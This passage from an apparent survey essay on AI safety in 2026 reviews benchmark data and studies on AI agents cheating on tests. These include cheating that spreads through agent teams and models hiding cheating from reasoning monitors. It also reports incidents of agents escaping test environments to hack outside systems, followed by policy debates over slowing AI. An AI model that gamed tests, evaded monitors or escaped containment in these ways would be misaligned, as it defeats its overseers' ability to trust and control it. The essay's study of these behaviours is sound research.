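| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Neon** | Google | 8.0% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Hydrogen** | Google | 18.6% |
| **Grok 4.7** | xAI | 50.9% |
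| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | Google | 62.8% |

Some of these gaps could be due to chance. The margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may not be much worse than Astra. But chance can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

Pace can't easily explain it either. Gray Swan's reports on four of the models it tested are dated between November 12 and 18, and those models' cheating rates range from 0.8% to 18.6%. The companies released them under the same competitive pressure and at the same stage of AI progress. The most likely explanation is that the companies trained their models differently, which suggests that a developer can do a good deal to reduce this kind of fault without waiting for the industry to slow down. Haste could still matter indirectly if the companies with worse scores rushed their training, but the tracker doesn't record how long each company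 spent on it.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest. The larger problem is that a low score can mean either that a model rarely cheats or that it cheats in ways nobody spots. In a 2025 experiment, Baker and colleagues penalised a model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. Under strong optimisation, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention to cheat.

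Cheating rates from different tests aren't comparable, because some tasks encourage cheating far more than others. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and most didn't admit it when asked. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor could miss cases.

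Clear instructions reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% when the instructions didn't mention cheating to 8.5% under the strictest rules, though a warning made four models cheat more often. If a few sentences can remove about three quarters of the cheating, much of it must depend on what a model treats as acceptable in a given situation.

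### Cheating that spreads

That dependence can also work in the other direction. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, having fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade cheating and told the agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly.

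When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's earlier submissions. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Most of the increase came from one sentence in the team instructions stating that the system would label code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 runs, while team agents that didn't read it cheated in 4 of 68.

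When the record showed that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the result, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents follow a teammate's cheating because the label "accepted" works as permission and because the record shows them a method that passes the faulty test.

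Warnings worked much better when the system had not approved the cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labelled "accepted". Vaid varied the label, not the timing, but in practice an automated check may accept work within seconds, long before anyone writes a warning. The time people have to respond therefore matters even for a fault this small.

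Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%.

The effect didn't last well. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. The habit seems to have depended mostly on the conversation, since the models never changed. It is not yet known whether the habit would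 become permanent if developers trained later models on such conversations.

Models differed here too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. An earlier study by Hu and colleagues found almost the opposite ranking, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. About 80% of Vaid's agents ran on a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the percentages may well differ in other kinds of work. Even so, a model that rarely cheats alone can cheat almost every time when it works with other agents, so tests of single agents could badly underestimate the problem.

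### When the damage was real

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks in an environment meant to isolate them. According to Faisal, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Agents escaped the environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that they were trying to find the answers to the test.

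Hugging Face disclosed an attack on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were involved. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the hack over several days.

Pursuing a high score was enough to lead these agents to hack Hugging Face, without needing a goal of gaining power or harming the company. This fits Omohundro's argument that harmless-looking goals can lead to harmful intermediate steps. The incident fits less well with the idea that machines act too fast for people to react. A hack that lasts for days leaves time to intervene, but only if someone knows it is happening, which was Wiener's point about off switches.

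Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a similar case, in which AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic also searched about 481 million of its own transcripts for cases like this. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and no others as serious. In all four, a faulty set-up had connected Claude to the internet after Claude had been told it was in a simulation. The rate is far lower than nine in 43 mostly because Claude had fewer opportunities, since only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough sign of internet access for a closer look.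 A fault can therefore seem extremely rare when a model usually lacks the means to act on it.

Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because newer models are better at noticing when someone is testing them. Either explanation could also account for the low scores on Gray Swan's tracker. The scores are evidence that developers can correct objectives if they come from better training, but if they come from models noticing the tests, they are what Bostrom warned about.

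### Safe because it isn't strong enough

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the "low" rating with several claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to be much more capable than they appear and that a severe hidden fault affecting everything a model does is very unlikely. Anthropic concedes that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

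Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked this case for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but did neither.

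This finding connects the two dangers more directly than any other measurement of 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a faulty model is able to turn that fault into a catastrophe. The risk is then 1 in 10,000. If the second chance rose to 1 in 2 for a later model and developers had made no progress on hidden faults, the risk would be 5%, or 500 times as high. To keep it at 1 in 10,000, developers would have to cut the chance of a hidden fault from 10% to 0.02%, and the pace of progress determines how long they have to do it.

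The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a similar warning from AISI that the harm from cheating could grow as models improve, even if they cheat no more often. Anthropic has considered a worse case, in which AI builds its own successors. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes the company's concern that rare faults could then compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them."

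Nobody has measured that, and the figures on either side are little help in predicting what would happen with superintelligence. One company moving at twice its historical rate could be at the start of explosive progress or about to level off. Distinguishing the two requires a series of comparable measurements that show whether each improvement in AI leads to a larger one, but the tests keep becoming too easy. *My picture of the present in AI* notes that METR's older benchmark, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, has mostly saturated.

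Researchers have counted only the faults that models failed to hide. Even a perfect record doesn't rule out occasional cheating. If Claude Opus 5.5 actually cheated in 3.5% of runs like Vaid's, it would still have about a 5% chance of completing 84 of them without cheating. At that rate, an agent that faced 1,000 such choices a day would cheat about 35 times a day. Thousands more runs would reduce the uncertainty, but only for programming problems with a faulty test, where cheating gains a model nothing except a passing grade. A superintelligence could face choices in which cheating would give it control of the test, the testers and everything else, and researchers could not repeat that experiment to measure how often it cheats.

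## 2026: the dispute over slowing AI or aligning it

People who can't rule out a hidden fault in an AI system can still try to gain time before the system is powerful enough for the fault to matter. Amodei made this case in September 2026, while running Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. "We Must Pace the Frontier" asked companies to improve their models more slowly. That went further than Amodei's June essay, which listed areas of policy that needed rethinking because of AI, and Anthropic's earlier proposal for testing the most advanced models.

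Amodei gave two reasons. One was recursive self-improvement, which he thought had begun across the industry. The other was the July attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, some of which sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The attack did little economic damage, but Amodei argued that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

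Amodei proposed slowing down for both reasons, although the first is about pace and the second is about objectives. Slowing down doesn't correct a swarm's objective, so it helps only if researchers use the time to reduce the misalignment before capabilities catch up. His plan therefore depends on alignment research going well.

The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
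2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination raises legal difficulties, so it would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei thought slowing AI would have made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment risks felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By contrast, he considered current models an almost endless source of insight into how AI goes wrong.

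This is a good argument about experiments on models, and it fits Bostrom's calculation that a pause can be worth more late than early. It is less convincing about other preparation, such as laws and treaties, which take years to negotiate. Governments could have started on them in 2023 whatever GPT-4 could do. The argument could also justify waiting again, since researchers will probably learn more from next year's models than from this year's. At some point the extra knowledge is no longer worth the extra danger, and Amodei thinks that point has come.

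In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) objected more to who was calling for a slowdown than to the call itself. He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asked whether the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position could sincerely want everyone to slow down and also benefit from rules that kept its rivals behind it.

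### Five rules and a two-week wait

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. It has five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and the government could block both releases and internal training.
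- Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.
- After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it.
- Models that reached certain levels of capability could not go into training or use without matching gains in safety and security.

The fourth rule targets recursive self-improvement. Amodei sees a broad range between using AI to tidy up code, which companies have done for years, and AI that builds its successor with no human involvement or understanding. He thinks the second would be dangerous, and the wait is his attempt to draw a line between them.

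Anthropic would start with a wait of only 14 days. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that safety and security teams could use a new model during that time, and that Amodei called the company's steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic also delayed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November until at least January. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said he could extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory. More than 100 staff were moving to safety work, including several who had led work on capabilities.

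Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial". His reason was that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which suggests that investors expected the cost to be small or thought the company would benefit in other ways.

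Amodei calls his wider strategy the Race to the Top. He asks new Anthropic employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that this is a bad tradeoff if Anthropic's best practices are still far from good enough, because rivals would copy its speed along with its practices.

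### How much time would this gain?

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put Amodei's proposals into the project's forecasting model. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives median delays to two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
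|---|---|---|
| **14 days** | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| **60 to 90 days** | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Both rows are for a wait that companies apply throughout the takeoff, and in the second row the wait also starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Postponing just one pre-training run by six weeks has a much smaller effect: in the model, it delays dangerous AI by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Because the rest of the company's research continues in the meantime, the postponement can hurt a company in a close race and still barely change when dangerous AI arrives.

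Olle Häggström, who also criticized Bostrom's paper on timing, did a rougher calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. With a 14-day wait for each generation, the delay adds up to 84 days, and he considers six generations a hopeful guess.

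Häggström assumed for simplicity that nothing improves during a wait, but a company can keep working with its previous model. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one, 14 days of work with the old model achieves as much as 14/s days with the new one, so each wait delays progress by 14 × (1 − 1/s) days. If each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last, six waits add up to a delay of 28 days. If each generation doubles the speed, the delay is 42 days, and it approaches 84 days only as s becomes very large. A wait of fixed length thus delays progress more when self-improvement is faster, which is a sensible property for a speed limit, but never by more than 14 days.

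The value of any of these delays depends on how much safety work remains. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter, so he concludes an international deal is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

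Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how to set the pace. Amodei would stop a model at a given level of capability until its safeguards had improved to match. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. He doesn't think people know enough about assessing risk to avoid disputes over which models are safe. A cap doesn't require anyone to judge that, but it also slows research that would have been harmless.

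Häggström compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He first understood Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50 km/h, but revised that to 85 km/h after the November essay. He thinks both speeds are too fast and the driver has to stop.

The safe speed of AI development depends on how early developers can detect danger, as in the earlier example of driving in fog. Amodei's proposals make sense if embedded evaluators and better tests can detect it in time. METR's October review gives Häggström some support, since METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk. But his car comparison has only one driver. If Anthropic stopped and its rivals didn't, everyone would still face the danger he describes.

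### A limit on how far AI goes

OpenAI made a different proposal on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Companies would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold.

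The proposal would limit the level AI reaches, whereas Amodei's wait would only slow its progress. At half the speed, AI would reach the same level in twice the time, but a limit could keep it below that level for as long as people chose.

OpenAI's reason is that alignment might not be enough. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the warning that even if people built perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". An aligned system would presumably stop when people told it to, but they would have to know when to tell it. For example, a minister's AI adviser might propose a thousand policies a day, each with a justification that no human could follow. The minister could veto any of them but would have no good grounds for choosing which, so the veto would give little control.

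The ministry might accept that arrangement if the policies turned out well for years. Most people fly without understanding how an aircraft's control system works, but engineers do understand it, and passengers would hear about it if planes began to crash. OpenAI's warning matters most for decisions whose results nobody could judge afterwards.

OpenAI suggests comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns a one in ten chance to each word that comes next, its perplexity is 10. Better predictions lower the number. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had proposed the measure a week earlier and published OpenAI's own scores.

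Perplexity doesn't level off as quickly as exam scores do, but it is a proxy for what people care about. Language models have predicted text better than people for years, so perplexity alone doesn't show how far a model exceeds people at persuasion or research. Further training on difficult tasks can also make a model a better researcher without improving its text prediction. A company facing a limit on perplexity would have a reason to look for improvements that the score missed, much as the boat scored points in a way the race's designers hadn't intended.

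Constantin points out that OpenAI didn't set the first limit, name anyone to check that companies respected it, or describe what would happen to a company that exceeded it. OpenAI said only that the first limit should depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. In a commentary with the same title as the statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) considers the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

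That description is fair if whoever sets the limit can raise it at will. The limit would be real if it could be raised only after someone independent agreed that the safeguards work, because that might take decades. OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes accept delays. In September, it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from an environment meant to contain it. But it wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and a company would find it much easier to pause after an embarrassing escape than to stop a successful model that exceeded an agreed limit.

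### Building the brakes

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, had set out a useful way to sort these proposals in March. He works at Anthropic but was writing for himself. He distinguishes three things that people need in order to develop advanced AI safely:

- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, and includes most alignment research.
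- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development would be.
- Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

Amodei's embedded evaluators are a form of risk evaluation, his waiting period is a form of restraint, and the staff who moved to alignment are working on safety progress. Risk evaluation and restraint depend on each other. To use invented numbers, suppose a test detects half of all dangerous models and regulators stop 80% of those it detects. They then stop 40% of dangerous models. Perfect enforcement would raise this to 50%, while a perfect test would raise it to 80%. But even a perfect test would not help if nobody had the power to stop a model that failed it.

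Carlsmith's basic argument for restraint is that safety progress takes time, and people will fail if they don't have enough time at each stage to make the next one safe. Having AI do the alignment research doesn't change this, because AI needs time too. He thinks opponents of restraint who accept that there may not be enough time are in effect planning to die in any scenario where survival requires slowing down. He particularly favors "building the brakes", which means gaining the ability to slow down before knowing whether it will be necessary. Someone who expects alignment to be easy could support that too, just as people who expect a safe journey still want a car with brakes.

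The practical difficulties are greater. Governments can control computing power because the most advanced AI needs huge amounts of it, and it comes from a very specialised supply chain. Algorithms are much harder to monitor, and as they improve, any computing power outside the restrictions becomes more dangerous.

Suppose governments ban training runs above a certain size, and a hidden site has 1% of the computing power needed for a forbidden model. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as estimated earlier, the site could train that model after about two and a half years. If the restrictions also slowed algorithmic progress to a doubling each year, it would take more than six and a half years. So if the people at the site could get the latest methods, a ban on large training runs alone might work for only a few years.

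Stopping AI development, which Carlsmith calls red-lighting, is also simpler than deciding when to resume it, which he calls green-lighting. Countries could agree to halt without revealing much about their systems, but an international body that approved new systems would probably need to see algorithms that companies and governments want to keep secret. Such a body could also concentrate power, one of the main harms Carlsmith thinks restraint could cause. He also worries that democracies could unwisely weaken their position relative to authoritarian governments, and that a badly run slowdown could provoke a backlash. He still thinks people should try hard to develop the option of slowing down.

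### Washington and Beijing

Amodei's second and third steps need governments, and the first response was discouraging. Parekh writes that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported the September essay within hours, that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented, and that Washington then called it a hoax. The White House has since moved somewhat toward Amodei's position. Parekh notes that it advocated measures similar to embedded evaluators in its Accord on Super Intelligence and took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline helps people respond to accidents but doesn't slow AI development.

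Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that limit its access to advanced chips. He wrote in September that coordinated pacing could give companies time for safety work without sacrificing America's lead. Preserving that lead makes the plan easier to defend in Washington but gives China less reason to join, since agreeing to slow down while it is behind would preserve its disadvantage. Under Lifland's plan, America would pause first, which might look more sincere, but it would give up some of its lead without knowing whether China would respond.

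The dispute also concerns what happens if a slowdown never ends. Amodei thinks pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that safe AI was impossible. He illustrates the harm of delay with his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later. Bostrom went further, calling a general halt to technological development an existential catastrophe in itself. OpenAI, by contrast, would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

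Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the fear of a permanent halt is badly out of proportion. She compares it to a person on fire not wanting anyone to put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that a halt is unlikely to last forever, because if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, later generations are unlikely to forget about it.

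Germany's closure of its reactors is only weak evidence that the whole world would give up something as useful as advanced AI for centuries. Every later government would have to make the same choice. A permanent world authority of the kind Belrose feared might impose that choice, so the risk depends more on how people enforce a halt than on the halt itself.

### Should one company stop by itself?

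Until governments act, each company and each of its employees must decide alone what to do. In the autumn, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argued against a strategy called SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Under SURA, as Vitalik Buterin (2026) explains in *Contra Scott on SURA*, people who think their company is recklessly building a technology that could end the world should leave immediately and explain their concerns to governments and the press.

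Alexander still supports a global pause, which he calls plan A, but he also wants to keep plan C open. Under plan C, the more careful companies would build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they could. They would then use their lead to make it safer, and release it at the last moment before less careful rivals caught up.

The two strategies use a lead differently. Suppose a careful company is three months ahead of a rival that will build dangerous AI in 24 months. If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, the world gains at most three months, because the rival still builds dangerous AI in month 24. Under plan C, the careful company builds its own in month 21 and has three months to study it, and may learn far more from it than from any earlier model.

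But the careful company's progress can also speed up its rival, which copies its methods and fears being left behind. If the rival then finishes in month 20 instead of month 24, the company still has its three-month lead, but everyone has lost four months. Plan C is then worthwhile only if three months with the finished system are worth more than the four months lost before it exists, and only if the company waits. Waiting would use up its lead while it had the most valuable product in the world and strong commercial reasons to release it.

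Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, also argues that capabilities work uses up the available time, but his main objection is moral. He argues that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have an extremely good reason to continue, and should tell others to stop too. Häggström agrees, and adds that this duty doesn't depend on what competitors do. Mowshowitz also thinks he and Alexander differ less in practice than it seems, since both want a global pause.

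Buterin's complaint is about who gets to decide. He compares plan C to the view of a technology entrepreneur who openly wants America to dominate. He finds Alexander's version much more thoughtful but thinks the two are nearly the same plan, in which a group that believes it is good races ahead of everyone else. The objection is important because other groups can reason the same way. If Anthropic, OpenAI and a Chinese laboratory each see themselves as the careful one, then by plan C's logic, all three should accelerate.

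Neither side can predict how others would react if a company stopped. The decision might persuade governments to act, which could gain years of time instead of three months, or it might drop out of the news within weeks. If every employee who worries about hidden objectives leaves, those who worry least will decide whether to release the next model. This is a reason for some safety researchers to stay, but a much weaker one for people whose job is to make models more capable.

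### Dividing the effort

Most people who want to reduce the danger don't run an AI company, but they can choose where to put their money and time. Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated this choice in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* They exchanged statements in private and revised them in reply to each other until both were ready to publish. Each persuaded the other on many points, and their positions converged a lot, though they had not moved much closer in an earlier debate on another subject.

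A hypothetical calculation shows why people who start on opposite sides might end up closer together. Suppose superintelligence is two years away and a group of donors has one unit of money a year. Spending it all on campaigns to slow AI gains four more years, and spending less gains proportionately less time. The rest of the money pays for alignment research. The total research is the yearly effort multiplied by the years available. The table gives that total for three levels of alignment research by other people.

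| Donors' share for alignment | Years available | Others do none | Others do 1 unit a year | Others do 3 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 6 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| **25%** | 5 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 16.25 |
| **50%** | 4 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| **75%** | 3 | 2.25 | 5.25 | 11.25 |
| **100%** | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The donors' best choice depends on how much alignment work others are doing. If nobody else works on alignment, the donors should spend three quarters of their money on it, because extra years are useless when no one is doing the research. If others already do three units of alignment work a year, the donors should spend everything on slowing AI, because each extra year gives those researchers another year to work. This supports Nielsen's advice to work on what the market neglects, which may include the search for hidden objectives.

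It depends at least as much on whether a slowdown is achievable. In the last column, the donors should spend their whole budget on slowing AI if doing so would gain a year or more, and on alignment if slowing would gain six months or less. Lifland's estimates suggest that a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would gain up to about five months, while a lasting international agreement could gain many years. Two people could agree on every other number and still choose opposite remedies because one expects such an agreement and the other doesn't.

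The calculation treats every unit of research as equally useful, which is probably its worst mistake. If Amodei is right, a year of work on the models of 2026 may be worth several years of work on the models of 2023, and some work could do harm. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, training removed the visible signs of cheating but not the cheating itself. Researchers who do this make a system look safer and remove evidence that might have persuaded governments to slow down. Donors who fund alignment therefore need to ask whether a project would reveal a fault or hide it, and donors who fund a slowdown need to ask what researchers will do with the time.
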